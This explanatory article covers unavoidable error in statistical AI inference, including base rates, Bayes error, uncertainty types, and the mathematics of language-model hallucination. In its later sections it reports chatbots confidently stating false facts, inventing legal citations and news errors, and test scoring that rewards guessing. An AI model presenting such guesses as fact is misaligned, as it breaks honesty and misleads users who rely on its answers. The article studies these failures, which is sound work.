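# Unavoidable Error in AI Inference, and What Users Need to Know About It

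## What is a statistical inference, and what counts as an error?

Statistical inference means drawing a conclusion about an unseen fact from data that do not establish it with certainty. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it. A bank's software estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, a hospital's estimates whether an X-ray shows a tumour, and a chatbot's estimates which words should follow a question. Because the data are consistent with more than one answer, even well-built systems get some of these estimates wrong. The questions for statisticians, psychologists and regulators are how often and when these errors occur, and how much users ought to know about them. Some organisations would rather not disclose the answers, mainly because they fear that people will use them to cheat.

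BreastScreen Norway, the national breast cancer screening programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two years. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara, a commercial AI model, on 117,709 of the programme's past examinations and compared its scores with what doctors had found. The model scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. Its newer version gave a 10 to 12,605 examinations. Doctors diagnosed cancer after 778 of these (about 6%), either at the screening or within the next two years. The 80,483 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 included 77 cancers, or roughly one in a thousand. Scores of 10 and 3 are therefore both compatible with cancer or its absence, though cancer is much more likely at 10.

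The ambiguity lies partly in the images. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists review 240 mammograms that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% for risk. Half came from women with cancer and half from women who remained free of it for six years. In 86 of the 120 mammograms without cancer, one of the models had marked small calcium deposits with no other sign. Such deposits were also the only visible sign of the tumour in 30 of the 120 mammograms with cancer. A lump with spiky edges was a much clearer sign of cancer, appearing in 35 of the cancer cases and none of the others.

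### Inference, deduction and looking things up

In a deduction, by contrast, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If every resident over 67 qualifies for a pension, and Anna is a resident aged 70, then Anna qualifies. Looking up a fact is also different from statistical inference. A clerk can find out what the pension office paid Anna in March by reading the amount in her record. When either procedure gives a wrong answer, one of the inputs is wrong, such as a mistyped date of birth, and correcting it corrects the answer. A statistical inference can be wrong even when every input is correct. The mammogram can be sharp and the software can run as its makers intended, yet it can give a score of 10 to a woman who is healthy. Part of this error is irreducible, meaning that no rule could avoid it with the same inputs.

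European law treats the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and distinguish AI from a database query that lists every customer who bought a certain product last month. The legal category does not quite match the statistical one. It includes software that deduces conclusions from rules supplied by human experts, and excludes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, although that forecast is a crude statistical inference. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, is closer to the statistical sense in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which tells organisations to label AI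 outputs about people in their records as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts".

### From a score to a yes or no

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious". It usually computes a number for each case, often an estimated probability, and flags the case if that number is at or above a cutoff. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a case that lacks the feature sought, and a false negative is a failure to flag a case that has it.

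Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, measured this with a different AI model on a larger Norwegian dataset of 1,017,208 examinations. Doctors had found 7,789 cancers in connection with these examinations, so the base rate (the share of all cases that have the feature sought) was about 7.7 per thousand. The table shows what happens when the model flags the examinations with the top 10%, 3%, 2% or 1% of scores. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the study's counts.

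| Examinations flagged | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False positives | Share of flags with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6,238 (80%) | 1,551 | about 95,500 | 6% |
| Top 3% | 5,215 (67%) | 2,574 | about 25,300 | 17% |
| Top 2% | 4,813 (62%) | 2,976 | about 15,500 | 24% |
| Top 1% | 3,942 (51%) | 3,847 | about 6,200 | 39% |

Every row uses the same model and images but a different cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is, so the data alone cannot determine it. Let *p* be the probability that a case has the feature, *A* the harm from a false positive and *B* the harm from a false negative. The average harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from flagging the case and *p* × *B* from passing it. Flagging therefore does less harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the cutoff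 should be 10%. This rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that about ten in every hundred cases with a score of 10% have the feature. Transpara's scores only rank examinations by risk and are not probabilities.

Even for a yes-or-no question, someone has to decide what counts as a miss. Of the 7,789 cancers, 1,812 were "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had found no cancer. Some of those tumours may have been too small to see on the mammogram, or may not have existed yet. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if every interval cancer counts as a miss, the programme's usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each image, caught 76.7% of cancers. Counting fewer interval cancers as misses would raise that figure without any change in what the radiologists did.

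### What a flag means

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. Its software flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The software gives the right answer for 9,500 of the 10,000 claims, so its vendor can truthfully call it 95% accurate. But only 95 of the 590 flagged claims, about 16%, are fraudulent. A caseworker who takes "95% accurate" to mean that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be a fraudster is badly mistaken, because roughly five in six flagged claimants are honest. The absence of a flag is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged claims are fraudulent.

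The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of them makes a large pile. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of positives that the software catches and *f* the share of negatives that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same software and a base rate of 10%, there would be 950 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 68% of flags would be right. With a base rate of 50%, the figure would be 95%. So the software's accuracy alone is not enough to work out how likely a flag is to be right.

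Overall accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these claims but would catch no fraud. The ICO describes the opposite case, an inbox where 90% of the messages are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam would be 90% accurate but useless.

People often overlook the base rate, a tendency that psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with a mammography example in which 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, people, including physicians, often gave the test's detection rate when asked for this figure.

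A second look by a human helps, but it does not eliminate errors. In breast screening, radiologists who work with AI still decide which women to recall for further tests. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* collects results from several such programmes. Cancer was found in 17.9% of recalled women in a German study, 28.3% in a Swedish trial and 33.6% in Denmark's national programme. These are good results for screening, but most of the women recalled in all three did not have cancer.

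An error rate is always a share of some stated set of cases. The 495 wrongly flagged claims are 5% of the honest claims, just under 5% of all claims, and 84% of the flags, so "5% false positives" and "84% false alarms" can describe the same results. The false positive rate is usually the share of actual negatives, here the honest claims, that are flagged. The false negative rate is usually the share of actual positives, here the fraudulent claims, that are not flagged. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines both rates this way in its tests of programs that detect AI-written text. It reports the share of human passages that a detector flags as AI and, separately, the share of AI passages that the detector fails to flag.

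### When the output is text

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also makes inferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat it as a probability distribution over text, which its developers fit to a large body of examples. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The dates were plausible continuations of the question, but nothing in the question could identify the right one.

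Everyone can agree on what counts as a wrong birthday, but longer text has no such simple test. Even "hallucination" has more than one definition. It commonly means a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, but Kalai and colleagues note that it can also mean a statement without grounding in the training data or the user's prompt. A lucky guess at a birthday is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is true but ungrounded. If a model faithfully repeats a mistake from its training data, the statement is grounded, so it counts only under the first.

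Omissions are even harder to judge, because identifying one requires a view of what the text should have contained. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to check 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted in the summer of 2024 by listening to their consultations. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. An omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included, so a terse physician and a thorough one could grade the same draft differently. About 32% of the notes had a fault that lowered their quality score, and 5.3% had one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

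Any of these percentages could serve as the scribe's error rate, so comparisons between products can mislead. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. The number of words a mistake affects also doesn't show how much it matters. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, physicians reported a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the correct word was "moderate".

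An answer may also contain a true sentence with a citation that does not support it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. According to DW, the German broadcaster, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% contained major factual errors. The EBU and BBC explain a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. The 45% is a fair measure of how many answers could do so, but it does not mean that 45% of the answers were false.

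### How often, when, and for whom

An error rate describes how often a system is wrong, but not when. A system's error conditions are the circumstances in which errors are more frequent than usual. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 honest claimants in the benefits example have irregular incomes, and that the software wrongly flags 315 of them, along with 180 of the other 9,000. The false positive rate is still 5% overall, but it is 35% for people with irregular incomes and 2% for everybody else. A caseworker who knew this would treat flags for the two groups very differently.

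Errors in real systems are similarly uneven. Turnitin, which sells software for checking students' work, reported a false positive rate of about 1% when it launched its AI-text detector. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from a British higher education think tank, points out that such errors do not occur at random. Many detectors treat predictable phrasing as a sign of machine writing, and people who write carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns. For mammograms, Martiniussen and colleagues suspect that dense breast tissue makes errors more likely: 13 of their 120 high-scoring examinations without cancer fell into the densest category, compared with 4 of the 120 with cancer. These numbers are small, and a sample of only high-scoring examinations cannot yield an error rate for dense breasts.

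In the detector example, the teacher and the student both have a stake in the result, but their interests differ. The teacher is the user, a person who acts on a system's output. The student is the decision subject, a person the system makes a judgement about. Similarly, the caseworker and the radiologist are users, while the claimant and the woman having the mammogram are decision subjects. A false positive may mean an awkward hour for the teacher, but the student may lose a degree. The student may also have a motive for gaming the detector (changing what it sees to get a result they do not merit), which the teacher normally lacks. Some errors harm both the user and the decision subject. In the ICO's example of software that filters job applications, a false negative means that a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job and the employer loses a good candidate.

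Sometimes the user and the decision subject are the same person. Symptom checkers, for example, suggest a diagnosis from a description of how someone feels, and von Felten and colleagues note that these programs often serve people without medical training. Someone who enters their own symptoms has to decide what to do about the answer and bears the consequences if it is wrong.

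## Why can more data and better models not remove every error?

If two cases look identical to a system but have different answers, a system that treats them alike must get one wrong. *Why AI errors are inevitable and what that means for healthcare*, an article in Fast Company Middle East by Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, describes an example. Gershenson's group used the records of more than half a million students at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México to predict who would finish a degree on time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, yet some finished on time and others did not. The best algorithms were correct about 80% of the time. A better algorithm might beat that figure, but none could reliably predict the results of students with matching records and different outcomes.

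### The Bayes error

Suppose that 100 students have identical records and that 70 of them graduate on time. Predicting "on time" for all of them is wrong in 30 cases, and predicting "late" for all of them is wrong in 70. Predicting "on time" for a random 70 and "late" for the other 30 is wrong in 42 cases on average. The best rule is to predict the more likely outcome every time, and its error rate is the share of students with the other outcome, here 30%.

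Repeating this for every possible record, and weighting each by how common it is, gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach with those inputs. If η(*x*) is the probability that a case with inputs *x* has the feature sought, then

Bayes error = average over all cases of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, start from this formula. It contains no term for the amount of training data or the type of model, so improving either cannot lower the result. Researchers have derived related bounds for false statements by language models.

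As a worked example, imagine a blood test for a disease at a clinic where half of the patients have it. Healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients' scores follow the same curve, shifted to a mean of 2. A patient who scores below 1 is more likely to be healthy and one who scores above 1 is more likely to be sick, so the best cutoff is 1. That is one standard deviation above the healthy mean, and 15.9% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The test therefore flags 15.9% of healthy patients and, by symmetry, misses 15.9% of sick ones. Other cutoffs do worse overall:

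| Cutoff | Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients missed | All patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 26.1% |

Even a doctor who knew both curves exactly could not get the error rate below 15.9%. For example, 73% of the patients who score 1.5 are sick. Diagnosing them all as sick is the best policy, and it is wrong for 27% of them.

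The Bayes error counts false positives and false negatives equally, so the rule that achieves it is not always the one to use. With the 10% cutoff from the mammogram example, where a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic would flag every patient with a score of about −0.1 or higher. It would miss only 1.8% of sick patients, but it would flag 54% of healthy ones and misclassify 28% of patients overall.

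### A better input lowers the limit

Now suppose the clinic adds a second blood test that is just as informative as the first and whose random variation is independent of the first test's. The sum of a patient's two scores has a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 4 for sick ones. Its standard deviation grows only to √2, or about 1.41, because high and low readings partly cancel. The best cutoff is now 2, which is about 1.41 standard deviations from either mean, and the minimum error falls to 7.9%. The minimum would be 4.2% with three such tests and 2.3% with four.

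These gains depend on the tests being independent. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 among patients with the same condition, the minimum error rate would be 12.4%. If the new test duplicated the old one, the minimum would stay at 15.9%.

Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* gives the example of the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts. No program can distinguish them by shape alone, but a program that is also given the neighbouring characters usually can.

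Both curves are known in the clinic example, but in real problems nobody knows η(*x*), and estimates of the Bayes error can be badly wrong. Ushio and colleagues discuss a set of 10,000 small photographs for which researchers had collected about 50 opinions each. If 5 of 50 people disagree with the rest about whether a photograph shows an animal, one might estimate the unavoidable error for that photograph at 10%. The average of these estimates cannot be the true minimum, because an existing image model had a lower error rate, only 0.05%. The official answers came from searches for the original, larger images, but the volunteers saw versions only 32 pixels wide, so their disagreement reflected how hard the thumbnails were for people. Ushio and colleagues got more plausible estimates by adjusting the human opinions against the official answers.

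### Errors that developers can reduce

Most systems do worse than the Bayes error for several reasons, including a shortage of data. The clinic has to estimate its cutoff from past patients, and if a small sample led it to choose 1.3 instead of 1, it would misclassify 16.9% of patients. More records would reduce that to 15.9%, but no lower.

Data shortages are often worst for small groups. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, describes a risk-averse lending algorithm that rejects applicants from an ethnic minority because it has few records of similar people. This can happen even when the records are unbiased. More records of the same kind cannot change the fact that some applicants with similar finances will repay and others will default. But they would show how common default is in the group, and the lender could stop treating its own ignorance as a reason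 to refuse.

A system may also be unable to represent the right rule. Suppose that both very low and very high levels of a hormone indicate illness. A model that can only learn a single cutoff will miss one kind of patient however many records it has, because extra records only help it place the cutoff more precisely. A more flexible model could learn two cutoffs, but it can also mistake chance patterns in its training data for real ones. In *The Art of Misclassification*, Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) created a simple problem with one variable and two overlapping classes, for which the best possible rule is right 75% of the time. A large neural network did worse on it than a small one, even with a great deal of data.

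Faulty labels also cause errors. Labels are the answers that developers attach to training cases, and a model learns to reproduce them even when they are wrong. If a benefits office labels claims as fraudulent only when investigators have caught the claimant, every undetected fraud goes into the training data as an honest claim. Collecting more records in the same way adds more mislabeled claims.

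Finally, a system may meet cases unlike those it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns on the roads of San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. An error rate measured in San Francisco would also be a poor guide to the car's error rate in Boston. In the clinic, a new laboratory machine that added 1 to every score would make the old cutoff flag half of all healthy patients. Moving the cutoff to 2 would bring the error rate back to 15.9%, but someone would first have to notice the change.

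### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

Rudner and Toner point out that there is no mathematical guarantee that a model will perform as well in use as it did in testing. Some methods offer limited guarantees, such as a range that will contain the day's highest temperature 95 times in 100, but these depend on new data coming from the same process as the old.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that people who draw conclusions from experience assume that the future will resemble the past. They cannot prove this by logic, because supposing that nature will change its course involves no contradiction. They cannot prove it from experience either, because the fact that the future has resembled the past so far is evidence about tomorrow only if they already assume that the resemblance will continue.

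This problem of induction is separate from the Bayes error. It would arise even for a rule that had never been wrong, since no run of past successes makes the next one certain. It is no reason to expect frequent errors or to think that all predictions are equally good. Hume thought that people would and should keep learning from experience, and he attributed the practice to custom rather than proof. An AI developer who relies on a test result must therefore always judge that future cases will be similar enough to the ones tested.

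In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved a related result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. All learning methods have the same average error on cases outside their training data if every possible relationship between inputs and answers is given equal weight. Suppose three new patients may each be sick or healthy, and all eight combinations are equally likely whatever the earlier records show. Predicting that all three are sick gets three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in another three, and none right in the last, for an average of 1.5. Every other prediction has the same average, so a method trained on a million earlier patients does no better than random guessing.

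The theorem proves that no method is best at everything and that learning requires some assumption about which patterns are likely. It does not prove that methods perform equally well in practice. Most of the relationships in Wolpert's average have no pattern, and real problems are not a random sample of them. For example, people with similar blood tests tend to have similar illnesses. The theorem also does not prove that errors are unavoidable in any particular problem, because each of the eight combinations has a prediction that gets all three patients right. The overlap between the clinic's two curves is much stronger evidence of unavoidable error than Hume's argument or Wolpert's.

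### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to them. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as doubt about a patient at the clinic who scores exactly 1, comes from chance or ambiguity in the data and is usually defined as uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about where the average sick patient scores, comes from not knowing the right model, and more data should reduce it.

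A common way to measure the two is to train several models on the same problem and compare their predictions. The calculation uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models.

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between those predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten models all give a patient a 50% chance of being sick. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because the predictions are identical. If five models instead give 0% and five give 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because each individual prediction has zero entropy.

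Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this division is less clear than it looks. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers disagree even about cases as simple as the five-against-five split. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models say it is at its maximum. Others define it by how many explanations remain plausible, and say it is close to its minimum because only two are left. Researchers also disagree about the errors of the hormone model with its single cutoff. Those who take the model class as given call the errors aleatoric, since no amount of data will remove them, while those who allow a switch to a better class call them epistemic.

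Measurements do not separate the two kinds cleanly either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then added photographs of house numbers to the test. The models had never seen house numbers, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high for them. It was not systematically higher than for the familiar photographs, partly because several models can make the same mistake with high confidence. Aldomà and colleagues propose a third category, domain uncertainty, for whether an input belongs to the kind of data a model was built for.

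Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the reducible kind, conflicts with the usual measure of it. The proof uses a made-up problem with two types of case. Labels for type A are coin flips, while every type B case has the same unknown label. A single type B case would reveal that label, but the training data contain only type A. Under the usual measure, the uncertainty about type B is epistemic, even though no amount of the same data can reduce it. A hospital that had tested a drug only on adults could have a similar problem when treating children.

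Real data are rarely divided so neatly. Young also considers training data that include a few type B cases and finds that the uncertainty shrinks, but slowly. If one case in 10,000 is type B, it takes thousands of cases to make much difference. Developers should therefore ask where new data will come from as well as how much they will get.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the inputs. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss with better than even odds, even though coin tosses are a textbook case of chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The clinic's new blood test did this. *The frame problem in quantitative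 practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a decision about where to stop refining a model, and "not a property of the world".

The distinction is still useful, because even a rough division can help someone judge whether more training data is likely to reduce error before they pay for it. But a vendor who calls an error unavoidable should be able to state which inputs and type of model they are assuming.

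### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 research competition, shows how hard it is to tell in practice how much error is irreducible. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

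The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored the entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the training data's average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means squared errors were 20% smaller than with the average, so the typical error was only about a tenth smaller. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

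The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and all the teams tended to predict poorly for the same families. This makes it unlikely that the teams simply chose poor methods. But it does not prove that the remaining error was irreducible, because every team used data from the same limited set of families.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions of school grades had failed. They divide the error into two parts:

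average squared error = variation among children with identical data + average squared gap between the prediction and the true mean for such children.

Some variation in outcomes can't be predicted from the given data, even by the best possible model. "Learning error" is the gap between that model's predictions and those of the model actually trained. It was probably large in the Fragile Families Challenge, because there were only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had been a yes-or-no question, there would have been vastly more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

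The team interviewed 40 of the families to look for the sources of irreducible error. They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. Some children's lives had changed after the last data were collected. The father of a girl called Bella in the paper died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended school online, had moved to the basement for a term and often played video games there. His grade average that term was 1.75 out of 4, compared with a predicted 3.15. It recovered after his mother ended the arrangement.

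Other causes already existed when the researchers collected their data, but the survey missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning and grandparents who gave her an address in a better school district. Her average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option. In her interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, lower than the predicted 2.71.

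A questionnaire completed at age nine cannot record a death that happens at age twelve, even if it includes questions about neighbours and more answer options about mothers. Lundberg and colleagues also note that adding variables can reduce irreducible error but make learning harder unless there are also many more people to learn from.

Later research supports the idea that the kind of input matters. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used data on British people born in a single week of 1958, who at age 11 had written short essays imagining their lives at 25. Together, a language model's numerical representation of these essays, teachers' ratings and genetic data explained 38% of the differences in how far people had got in education by age 33. When Wolfram used only background variables like those in the Challenge's simple model, accuracy was about as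 low as the Challenge had found. The country, period and outcome were different, so the 38% does not show how well anyone could have predicted the American children's grades. Even with the richer data, 62% of the differences remained unexplained.

### Answers that can be checked

Nobody can check at the time of a mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer in the next two years. Other answers are easy to check. A computer may take a long time to find the factors of a large number, but multiplying them together quickly shows whether they are right. When answers are this easy to check, an AI system can make many mistakes without misleading anyone.

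Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A language model may produce hundreds of failed attempts before it finds a proof that Lean accepts. The failures take time and money, but they don't make the accepted proof less reliable. If the model never finds a proof, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

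Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended. This is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it can go wrong in subtle ways. For example, division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's standard library sets the result to zero for convenience. Lean will therefore accept a proof that there is a number *x* for which 1/*x* = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader who gave the statement its ordinary meaning would believe something false.

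## Why do language models state falsehoods, and which of these are avoidable?

Users can rarely check a chatbot's answer as easily as Lean checks a proof, so it matters whether the chatbot says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Often it gives a plausible falsehood instead. Kalai and colleagues, who reported DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays, trace such falsehoods to both stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, they adjust it to give more useful answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable for a base model, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Nature published a revised version of their paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,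 2026).

### The "Is-It-Valid" test

The mathematical part of the argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. For recognition, Kalai and colleagues use a test called "Is-It-Valid", which consists of statements to label as valid or false. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from all the plausible false statements.

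A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The model's label for a statement is "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, and "false" otherwise. The theorem links its mistakes on the test to the mistakes it makes when it generates text:

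error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements it labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. Texts with a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the model's output and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between those two shares.

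For example, suppose the only statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, real text mentions each person equally often, and the training data cover 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model can memorise the 800 birthdays, but for each of the other 200 people it can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which puts every date, including the right one, just below the cutoff. On the test, the model therefore rejects those 200 true birthdays and labels everything else correctly. True statements are half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 10%. The memorised birthdays make up 80% of both its output and real text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements concern the 200 missing people and 364 in 365 of those are wrong.

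The proof handles the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement has a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so it adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate. It adds only half of 1/|E| to the misclassification rate, because half of the test is divided equally among the false statements. If the model rejects true statements that make up 20% of real text, then a calibrated model must also put 20% of its own output below the cutoff. At most |V| of the statements below the cutoff are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can account for very little of that 20% and the rest must be false.

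A model could escape the bound by replying "I don't know" about the 200 missing people. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. All of its output would lie above the cutoff, compared with 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. Pretraining discourages this because it heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. Real text includes the 200 birthdays, so a model that gave them no probability would score very badly. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's pretraining score. They also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

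The underlying problem is that a good predictor of text is not necessarily a good source of facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all will be false.

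### Facts that appear only once

The example assumed that 200 birthdays were missing from the training data. Developers can estimate the actual number from the data they have, using a method that Alan Turing devised. If many facts appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all. For example, if the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of these are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, the chance that the next such statement will be about someone whose birthday is not yet in the data is roughly 20%.

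The paper's best-known result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

The result originated with Kalai and Vempala, who considered models that generate text without a question and never decline to answer. The later paper adds both questions and "I don't know" responses. Its full bound also contains two correction terms:

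error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays with a once-seen share of 20% and a δ of zero, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

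The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the model is calibrated and that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. Most birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, but a twin's is not if the data include the other twin's. The assumption of error-free training data matters less, because mistakes in the data would probably raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala's original version also needs the unseen facts to be about equally likely on average. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical follow-up, notes that without such an assumption their bound no longer rules anything out once the training data are large enough. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments on actual models by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

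For facts that the data repeat often, such as national capitals, the bound is zero or lower and models rarely make mistakes. They should rarely make mistakes with references to books and articles either, because authors, libraries and publishers all list them. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited made-up cases. A shortage of data does not explain these errors well. Both papers suggest that the models store the information poorly, and that consulting a database of real titles would help.
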